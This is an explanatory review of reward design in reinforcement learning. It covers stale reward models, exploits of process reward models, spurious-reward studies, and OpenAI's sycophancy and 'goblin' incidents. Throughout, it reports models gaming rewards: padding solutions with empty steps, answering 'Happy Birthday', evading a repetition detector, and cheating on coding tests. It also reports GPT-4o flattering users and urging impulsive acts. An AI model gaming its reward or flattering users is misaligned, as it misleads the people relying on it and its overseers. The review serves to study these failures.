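In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, so the reward model never learned from the policy's later behaviour. A simulated annotator chose the clip with the higher true game score, so the labels were correct. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

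Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful training runs and used them to train new programs from scratch. The new programs did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where their predicted reward rose sharply while their true score fell.

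When comparisons continued throughout training, the group found no lasting reward hacking of this kind. Once a program started to exploit a mistake in the reward model, clips of the exploit appeared among the comparisons, and the annotator could rate them as worse. The program stored its moves without rewards and scored them with the current reward model each time it reused them, so that old experience reflected the latest corrections.

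Updating the reward model with new labels helps only if annotators recognise the exploit as bad. In the runs with human annotators, new labels arrived about every six hours, yet the reward models for Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge remained misaligned. The annotators kept rewarding what they had wanted to reward from the start. Wang and colleagues also warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

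### A critic that went out of date

Researchers have found a similar problem with written feedback for language models. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to act in simulated environments with the help of a *critic*, a second model that explains what went wrong in an attempt. The first model then tries again using this advice. A separate scorer rates both attempts, and the critic earns a reward based on the improvement.

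The ECHO method updates the critic along with the policy. To test whether updating the critic matters, the researchers froze it and left everything else unchanged. The table gives scores for Qwen3-4B.

| Environment | No critic | Frozen critic | Updated critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
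| DeepSearch (research questions) | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

In ALFWorld and SciWorld, results were worse with the frozen critic than with no critic. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, this happened only in SciWorld, where the score fell from 81.2 to 72.2. In DeepSearch, even a frozen critic clearly helped Qwen3-4B.

To explain the decline, Li and colleagues had another model describe the cause of each failed attempt at early, middle and late stages of training. The most common causes changed as the policy improved. Li and colleagues suggest that the frozen critic kept giving advice about earlier mistakes, and that the policy followed this advice even when it no longer applied.

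This shows that guidance can become harmful even when it doesn't change, but it is not a direct test of a frozen reward model because the critic did not set the reward. The method also relies on the scorer being right. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if the scorer is biased, both the critic and the policy may learn to exploit its mistakes.

### Training the policy and the judge in the same weights

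A designer could train one network as both the policy and the reward model, so that the two change together. Ibarz and colleagues tried sharing weights between them in 2018 and found that it destabilised training.

Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, tested a modern version on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small code-writing model. They froze its original weights and trained an *adapter*, added weights that make up about 1% of the total. In the baseline, the adapter learned only from rewards based on unit tests, which run the code and check its output. In the joint version, the same adapter also learned to choose the better of two programs and to repair failed programs.

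After five rounds, the joint version had moved about 34 times as far from the starting model as the baseline, measured by KL divergence (0.0822 against 0.0024), even though its distance penalty had a higher weight (0.03 against 0.02). The penalty applied only while the adapter was learning from the unit tests. Training on judging and repair then changed the same weights without a penalty.

The joint version solved more of its training problems as training went on, but its success rate on HumanEval, a separate set of 164 programming problems, fell from 79.6% to 77.1%, while the baseline returned to 79.6%. The average length of the programs it trained on also fell, from 185 tokens to 95. Batjargal and Tomuro suggest that the single-token answers in the comparison lessons pulled the adapter away from writing full programs.

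The difference on HumanEval is about four problems in a single run, so it could be chance. The drift is much clearer, but its cause is uncertain. The joint version received more updates than the baseline, and its extra training put nearly all the weight on repairing code rather than judging it. The reward came from the unit tests throughout, so a corrupted reward can't explain the drift. Batjargal and Tomuro propose separate adapters for the policy and the judge, but had not yet tested them.

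## Partial credit for language models on coding and mathematics

On many coding and mathematics problems, a program can check a language model's work by running tests or comparing the final answer with a known one. Training then needs no reward model fitted to comparisons, and the task reward is usually accurate. It can still be sparse, because the model gets no reward for a problem until it solves it. Trainers therefore often add partial credit, which is a form of shaping.

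### Why failed attempts teach nothing

The usual training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Li and colleagues also used in their tests of small weights. GRPO calculates an attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model tries four times to fix a bug and earns a reward of 1 for each attempt that passes the tests.

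| Result | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| All fail | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| All fail, with partial credit | 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 | 1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 |

In the second row, all four attempts fail, so each attempt's reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. The same happens when all four succeed. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, that such groups are common even when the grader is correct. A model that fixes a bug in 5% of attempts will fail all four attempts 81% of the time.

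Partial credit gives the model something to learn from in these groups, but even a small amount can have a large effect. The best failed attempt in the third row earned only 0.3, yet its advantage is almost as large as that of the successful attempt in the first row. The same rescaling caused Li and colleagues' small weight on brevity to have such a large effect.

### Points for activity in software repair

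Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes six training runs in which partial credit kept a model training without making it better at the task. The 14-billion-parameter model trained on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from public code repositories. It worked by typing commands in a sealed environment with no internet access. In the first run, it received a reward of 1 if the repository's tests passed and 0 otherwise.

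That run collapsed within 30 training steps. Its entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, fell from 0.42 to 0.03, and its outputs shrank to about four tokens. The model almost never fixed a bug, so every attempt in nearly every group scored zero.

In the fourth run, Verma added points for activity, such as editing a file, running the tests and producing a diff (a record of changes to the code). Longer output and more commands also earned points. Attempts in the same group now had different rewards, and the reward signal was stable for the first time. The fifth run collapsed again. The sixth used a lower learning rate and stronger measures to preserve entropy, and it reached step 146 without collapsing.

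The model was still not fixing more bugs. Its average reward was 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at step 146, its highest rewards came from the same tasks as before, and only about 5% of attempts passed any test. Verma therefore distinguishes a stable run, in which the outputs stay varied and training doesn't collapse, from a useful one, in which the model also gets better at the task. The points for activity had helped keep the run stable, but according to Verma they taught the model to edit, test and produce diffs without repairing anything. Verma concludes that the problem is misaligned shaping, not shaping in general.

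The flat average reward doesn't fit this explanation well. If the model had steadily learned to collect more activity points, its reward should have risen. The runs don't isolate the effect of the points either, because the fourth run also changed how training averages its loss over tokens. Verma ranks the sparse test reward as the most serious problem, and also lists the model's limited ability and the misaligned points. No run gave partial credit for progress towards a repair, so we can't tell from these experiments whether better-chosen points would have helped.

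Li and colleagues' remedy of giving extra reward only to correct answers would not have helped here, because most groups would have gone back to all-zero rewards. Verma instead recommends *on-policy distillation*, in which the model makes its own attempts and learns to match a stronger model's probabilities for each token. This gives feedback on every token even when the attempt fails, but it needs a teacher that can fix the bugs. Verma had tried the method only on school-level mathematics, where the model was already almost as good as its teacher.

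### Paying for each correct step

In mathematics, partial credit can be tied more closely to the goal. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, usually by estimating whether the reasoning is correct so far. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained such models without human labels. They had another language model complete the solution eight times from each step, and labelled the step correct if any completion reached the right answer.

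This labelling doesn't test whether a step is useful. An empty step after a good start leaves the problem as solvable as before, so it can get the same label as the previous step.

Gao and colleagues added the step scores to a reward for a correct final answer. The language model learned to pad its solutions with short, pointless steps, and eventually wrote steps that contained only a word or an emoji. In one example, the process reward model gave these steps scores between 0.12 and 0.20. Because the scores were positive, hundreds of them added up to a return of 146.42, while the reward for a correct answer in the main experiments was 5.

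The group proposed two rules to stop this. *Clip* chooses a threshold η and changes each score r to

min(r − η, 0).

Steps that score above the threshold earn nothing, and the others receive a penalty. *Delta* gives each step its score minus the next step's score. The last step gets nothing because the final-answer reward already covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score. The rewards for a solution therefore add up to the score of its first step.

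Suppose four useful steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and a padded version adds ten empty steps that score 0.2 each.

| Rule | Total for four useful steps | Total with ten empty steps added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Clip, with η = 0.8 | 0 | −6 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Delta's rewards cancel much as they do in potential-based shaping, but without the same guarantee. In potential-based shaping, the remaining term depends on the starting state, which the learner can't change. With Delta, the return from any step onwards is the reward for a correct answer plus the score of that step, which the model writes itself. A wrong score can therefore still mislead the model, but only by a limited amount. Scores lie between 0 and 1 and a correct answer is worth 5, so a higher score can never outweigh a drop of more than 20 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer.

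Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model always chose its most likely next token.

| Reward | MATH score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90 |
| Final answer only | 30.58 |
| Final answer and plain step scores | 11.16 |
| Final answer and Clip | 30.30 |
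| Final answer and Delta | 30.68 |
| Final answer, Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

The score of 11.16 comes from the first of five passes through the data, because the model got even worse in later passes. Adding plain step scores made the model less than half as accurate as before training, even though it still earned a reward for correct answers. The two rules together removed the damage but improved on the final-answer reward by less than one point. In tests on six models, the rules improved almost every measure over the final-answer reward alone.

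### Judging a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, traced the problem to summing step scores. A solution with one wrong step is wrong, however many good steps surround it. Their method, PURE, therefore values a solution by its lowest-scoring step. Every step up to and including that one gets the lowest score as its return, and later steps get zero.

Suppose a solution starts with two steps of planning and then makes an error.

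| Step | Score | Return with a sum | Return with a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the solution | 0.8 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Continue planning | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Make a calculation error | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| State the answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the return is the sum of the step rewards, planning steps can earn a positive return even when the answer is wrong. Cheng and colleagues found that models trained this way learned to plan without solving the problem. If the return is the minimum step reward instead, extra planning can't make up for an error.

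They tested the minimum rule on about 8,000 problems. When they used a sum instead, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and its average score fell from 39.5 before training to around 30 by step 80. The next table gives average scores on five mathematics tests with the minimum rule and with a final-answer reward.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
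| Before training | 39.5 | 38.6 | 33.5 |
| Final answer only | 48.3 | 43.8 | 40.6 |
| Step scores only | 49.3 | 45.6 | 40.3 |
| Step scores, plus known answers for 10% of problems | 53.3 | 47.6 | 43.3 |

Training with step scores also reached the same accuracy on one of the tests in about 30% as many training steps. Designers hope to get this kind of speedup from shaping.

The combined reward did best on all three models, but its five-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes almost entirely from one test, AMC23, where the combined version scored 82.5 and the other two trained versions scored 60. On the other four tests, the three versions' averages range only from 45.3 to 46.0.

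The scores also come from the best version saved during each run, so they don't reflect a later failure. When step scores were the only reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was still improving well after step 25 but began to exploit the process reward model at step 270. It learned to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model scores steps in order, without information about whether more will follow, so it gave these harmless openings high scores. Taking the minimum step score doesn't help, because an answer without mathematics contains no mathematical error. Adding known answers for 10% of the problems prevented this failure.

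Known answers didn't prevent every failure. In another run that used them, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores. Once the model started to produce long, repetitive solutions with correct final answers, training became unstable and collapsed within five updates. The answer checker accepted these solutions, and the process reward model had not learned to penalise repetition. It helped little to withhold the final-answer reward from solutions flagged by a repetition detector, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

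### Step scores in later work

Later studies confirmed that step scores are risky when nothing else checks the answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, using process rewards alone. Its reward rose above 0.9, but its accuracy stayed below 4%. One process reward model encouraged elaborate but wrong reasoning. The other, which scored each answer by its lowest step score, encouraged answers with almost no content, much like those in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. A model this small would have struggled with AIME problems under any reward, so the important finding is that its reward could approach the maximum without its accuracy improving.

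*VeriGate* (2026) limits when step scores can affect training. If some attempts in a group succeed and others fail, it uses only the final-answer reward. If all of them fail, it compares their steps using a process reward model. According to Gupta and Joshi, this avoided the reward hacking that occurred when the process reward model supplied the whole reward. Under that reward, a small model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, fell from 71.11% to 31.16%.

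The rule works best on problems that the model will soon start to solve, because the final-answer reward then takes over. On tasks as hard as Verma's, most groups would keep failing, so the process reward model would still guide most of the training.

Step scores can also be ineffective without being harmful. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying several ways to divide solutions into steps and score them, using rules, other language models and measures of entropy. None gave a useful learning signal for any of the three model sizes on either dataset. Designs that seemed plausible were specific to one kind of problem, such as linear algebra.

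### Models that improved with random rewards

The strongest evidence against the idea that wrong signals hinder learning comes from experiments that removed the correct signal. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several rewards, some of them random or wrong. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the 500 problems in the MATH-500 test.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
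|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

The wrong answers may have helped because many were close to the correct ones, so the model still earned rewards for mostly correct reasoning. Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no such information. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, so random rewards should raise the probability of each kind of answer as often as they lower it.

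Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to *clipping*, a part of GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability (this is separate from Gao and colleagues' Clip rule). Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping blocks decreases below 0.72 but never blocks an increase. For a token with a probability of 0.1, it blocks both increases above 0.12 and decreases below 0.08. Over many random updates, clipping therefore favours what the model already tends to write.

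Before training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%, accounting for nearly half of the gain.

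Shao and colleagues tested the role of clipping by removing it in three ways. Without clipping, the model did not reliably improve over 650 training steps, and its accuracy rose or fell by chance from run to run.

### Why other models did not benefit

If random rewards strengthen existing habits, they should help only models whose habits are useful. Shao and colleagues tested this by making models begin every answer with a sentence saying they would use Python. Without any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. When trained with random or wrong rewards, most Llama and OLMo models improved little or scored lower.

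*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the difference between Qwen and Llama but proposed another cause, that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a new set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found only a marginal improvement on LiveMathBench, a newer test. The model improved on the same questions under correct, wrong and random rewards, which suggests that it had learned to present its answers better.

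Shao and colleagues' own results also suggest that familiarity with the test played a part. On AIME 2025 problems, which postdate the models' training data, the correct reward had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Part of the gain may come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained to reason better should at least beat the original model with a good prompt, which requires no extra training. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was so sensitive to its prompt that even irrelevant placeholder text could improve its score considerably.

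Researchers still disagree about why training on random rewards can improve a model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) compares such training with methods that make a model more confident in its existing answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the paper found the clipping effect too small to act as a learning signal, and found gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that two versions of an OLMo model changed by different amounts when trained on identical attempts and random rewards. It argues that random rewards can bring out only behaviour that the starting model can already produce from the information in the prompt.

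### When a wrong reward does harm

These results show that a model can improve on a test even when its reward is wrong. They suggest that the harm depends on what the model has to do to earn the reward. A model can't exploit a reward decided by coin toss, so its existing tendencies determine the result.

Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion about faulty graders. In one study they review, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02% on MATH-500 when the grader reversed its verdicts on 40% of the questions, and 75.85% when the grader made no errors. Random mistakes mostly slow learning, as the error-rate rule for human trainers predicts, although Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a 30% error rate.

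Errors that the model can trigger deliberately are much more dangerous. In another study in the survey, a grader for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the grader worked correctly. Shao and colleagues also rewarded every answer containing that word, which improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by at least as much as the Python prompt did. In their experiment the rule happened to encourage a useful way of solving problems, whereas in the arithmetic study it let the model earn rewards without solving them.

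Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points from random rewards but collapsed within 25 training steps when it was trained on the sum of its step scores. The step scores contained far more information about mathematics than the random rewards did, but they also gave the model an easy way to earn reward without finding the answer.

A higher test score after training is weak evidence that the reward was good. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies they counted that trained a model used Qwen. They recommend testing more than one model family and including a random reward for comparison. Cheng and colleagues used only Qwen models, so part of the improvement over the starting scores might have occurred with almost any reward. Their comparisons between rewards are more informative, because each comparison used the same starting model.

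## Two extra reward signals in ChatGPT

Most requests to a chatbot, unlike mathematics problems, have no answer that a program can check. OpenAI therefore trains the models behind ChatGPT on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. It has published accounts of two cases in which one of these rewards helped cause an unintended change in a model's behaviour. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. From late 2025, its models mentioned goblins more and more often, including in answers where goblins were irrelevant.

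### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Staff tested many small changes to training separately, then combined them into a single model. That model first learned to imitate good answers written by people or other models (*supervised fine-tuning*). It then went through reinforcement learning, which used several reward signals to rate its answers.

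The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but ratings can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

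An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if neither signal changes. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings carry a share w of the total weight, the combined rewards are

- candid answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w
- flattering answer: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w.

These are equal at w = 0.375, so flattery wins once ratings carry more than 37.5% of the weight.

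| Share of weight on ratings | Reward for candid answer | Reward for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 0.56 | 0.74 |

This can happen even if the primary reward keeps its weight of 1, because ratings pass the 37.5% threshold once their own weight exceeds 0.6. Two changes can also cause the problem together when neither would alone. If two new signals both score answers as the ratings do, and each carries 20% of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.72 to 0.58 with only one signal, but the flattering answer leads by 0.66 to 0.64 with both. OpenAI reported that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually, but that the combination may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

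Even a small lead can change behaviour a lot. Suppose the starting model gives the two answers equally often and training includes the usual penalty for moving away from that model, with β = 0.05. The trained model then flatters 23% of the time when ratings make up 30% of the weight and 77% when they make up 45%, by the earlier formula for such penalties.

### A similar reward at Meta

OpenAI has not published the weights it used, or a comparison of the same model trained with and without the ratings. Meta has published both for a similar reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of Meta's chatbot can add to a reply. About one reply in a thousand receives one. The group added this reward to those for helpfulness and safety, whose weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and tested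 the resulting models on real users, with at least a million prompts for each model.

| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users were twice as likely to give a heart to a reply containing "bye" as to the average reply, and the model trained with the highest weight on the Love reward sometimes said goodbye in the middle of a conversation. Both models trained on this reward asked about half as many follow-up questions as the model trained without it. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so it could do little to discourage pleasant falsehoods.

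These results support OpenAI's explanation because they show that a reward based on real users' reactions can make a model more pleasing and less helpful even at a low weight. They don't show what weight would have been safe for GPT-4o. Meta used a different signal and trained each reward on its own set of prompts, so its weights can't be compared with those in the worked example. Han and colleagues suggest giving the Love reward only to replies that score well on helpfulness, much as Li and colleagues rewarded brevity only in correct answers.

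Paid annotators also tend to prefer agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of the HH-RLHF comparisons in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Ratings can cause harm even if they favour flattery on only some questions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward answers. For example, if 10% of the model's answers are flattering but 30% of its highest-scoring answers are, training will make flattery more common.

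### Why the tests missed it

Before release, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It then gave the update to a small number of users in an *A/B test*, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. Those results also looked good, but the test was not a trusted reference. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such tests, and the update had been trained on those same ratings. If flattery raised the training reward, it would have raised the test result too.

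In the Meta experiment, the predicted rate of Love reactions across ten earlier models correlated at 0.95 with the rate among real users. Han and colleagues present this as a reason to use the reward model when deciding which models to release, but only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, discourages it. Only the "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to each new model, raised doubts. Some of the staff reported that the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

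The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, the company changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

*The New York Times* later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The resulting article, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), differs from the company's account of the testing. OpenAI had written that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss it. Four employees said that users in the A/B test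 were more likely to return to the new version daily, a measure that had become important to the company.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI restored in the rollback was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The ratings reward added in April can't explain sycophancy in a model released in March, so there was probably at least one other cause.

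In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it already used thumbs ratings to teach its models. A few days later, it said the April update had added a reward based on those ratings, and called its analysis an "early assessment". Employees told the *Times* that OpenAI had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. All three explanations involve user feedback, but they don't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the new reward, its weight or the other changes.

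### Criticism and promised changes

Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, criticised the company in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* for not running the right tests. Adler asked what a sycophancy test would have shown and questioned whether the rollback had solved the problem. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, took the use of vibe checks as evidence that the whole industry runs on "vibes", though in this case the vibe check gave a better warning than the measurements did. Willison also told Fortune (2025) that people might base important decisions on advice meant only to make them feel good. Lambert (2025) argued in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that the episode was far more than a problem with training methods.

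OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let some users try new models before a general release. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with honesty or personality even when the A/B results are good. The last change addresses the April decision most directly, because it lets testers' doubts outweigh A/B results, which flattery can improve.

The company also said it would revise how it uses feedback and give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It did not say in either account that it would stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. Long-term satisfaction would probably be harder to gain through flattery, but it is also harder to train on. Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals, such as whether users keep using a chatbot, can be much harder to model than reactions to single replies.

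OpenAI also promised to let users choose between several default personalities. One of the personalities it later offered led to the second case.

### A reward that favoured goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was too familiar. OpenAI searched ChatGPT's answers for verbal habits and found that "goblin" had become 175% more common since the launch and "gremlin" 52% more common. Neither increase seemed alarming. With GPT-5.4, a few months later, ChatGPT mentioned the creatures even more often, mostly in metaphors, and the company investigated again. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes what the company found.

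The word "goblin" appeared mostly in responses to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". Its system prompt contained instructions to be a playful and wise mentor and to use playful language to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average non-Nerdy response.

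A playful prompt might cause some of this difference without any training. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

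This is more direct evidence than OpenAI published about GPT-4o, because it identifies a particular reward and measures how often that reward favoured creatures. But the 76.2% figure does not show how strongly the reward favoured them or how much weight it carried. Outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. OpenAI does not report comparing outputs that were identical except for the creature, which would have separated the effect of the word from that of the style.

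The two cases also call for different corrections. User ratings contain useful information about quality, so reducing their influence could have kept that benefit and avoided the flattery. In the worked example, candid answers again score higher if the weight on ratings falls from 40% to 20%. The preference for goblins was an accidental part of the Nerdy reward and had no such benefit at any weight. A lower weight would only have slowed the habit's growth.

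### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. But creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as they did with it during training. OpenAI concluded that the behavior had transferred from the Nerdy training.

The same network produces answers with and without the Nerdy personality, so an update made in one setting can affect the other. A language model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If training raises a rare word's score by 1.1 in both settings, its probability roughly triples in both, because e^1.1 ≈ 3. In an invented example, the probability might rise from 0.3% to 0.9% with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.004% to 0.012% without it, which is a much smaller absolute increase.

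OpenAI also describes a second way training can strengthen a verbal habit. Developers often use a model's answers as examples for later supervised fine-tuning. If those examples include rewarded answers that contain the habit, the model becomes even more likely to produce it.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers mention a goblin, and these answers are twice as likely as others to become training examples. The new examples then contain about 2% goblin answers. If each new model copies the rate in its training examples and the developer repeats the selection, the share rises to 3.9% and then to 7.5%. If the developer then removes the preference for goblins, the share stays at 7.5%, because each new model still learns the habit from the previous model's answers.

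In the corridor example, deleting a handwritten bonus was enough to restore the right reward. Training on reused outputs can preserve an error even after such a correction, because the data still contain it. OpenAI also says outputs can be reused as preference data, which could make the habit part of a new reward model.

This helps explain why GPT-5.5 still had the habit. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and further searches found the same habit with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even excluding Nerdy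 responses.

Bogdanovici pointed out on a personal blog that OpenAI's account gives no absolute rates, so a 175% increase could mean a rise from 1 mention in 10,000 responses to 2.75. The blog post also noted that the account doesn't separate the effects of the Nerdy prompt, the reward, the reused data and users who imitated the model. OpenAI acknowledged that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, and it did not report training a model without the Nerdy reward for comparison.

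### An outside test with small models

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested when such a habit spreads. They fine-tuned two small open models on answers that all mentioned goblins, using the same system prompt throughout, then measured how often the word appeared under other prompts.

How far the goblin habit spread depended on the training prompt. In models trained with the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, it stayed mostly confined to that prompt, under which they mentioned goblins about 62 percentage points more often than under others. In models trained with "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. One of them, Qwen3-4B, mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under the training prompt and 39.4% under other prompts.

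Zhao and colleagues explain this by proposing that a model has a default character that affects its behaviour under every prompt. Training under a prompt close to the default changes this character, while training under an unusual prompt mainly changes one specific to that prompt.

Earlier training can also remove the separation. When the group trained a model on goblin answers under three character prompts, its average rate under other prompts was only 0.4%. When the model had first learned the habit without a system prompt, the rate was 68.0%, although that first round of training alone had already brought it to 46.4%.

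These results suggest that reused outputs may have mattered more in OpenAI's case than the Nerdy reward alone. If the model learned the habit from those outputs outside the Nerdy prompt, the habit could have spread to its default behaviour. But OpenAI has not published which prompts accompanied the reused outputs. The experiment also trained the model to imitate goblin answers directly, and a reward could spread a habit differently. In a separate test by the same group, reinforcement learning under a programmer prompt taught Qwen3-4B to cheat on coding problems, and the cheating spread to every other prompt they tried.

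### What each remedy can reach

A rollback is quick and removes everything the latest update introduced, including its improvements. It helps only if an earlier version was free of the problem. The March version of GPT-4o already had the problem. The goblins had built up over several models, so OpenAI would have had to go back at least as far as GPT-5 to remove them.

Removing a faulty reward stops it from strengthening the behaviour, but doesn't undo what the model has learned or clean the data it has already produced. OpenAI therefore also filtered the data. Filtering works well for known words, but it can remove legitimate uses. Most mentions of frogs, for example, turned out to be appropriate. Filtering also misses habits nobody has noticed, and Bogdanovici predicts that if goblins are removed, the model will develop another stylistic marker.

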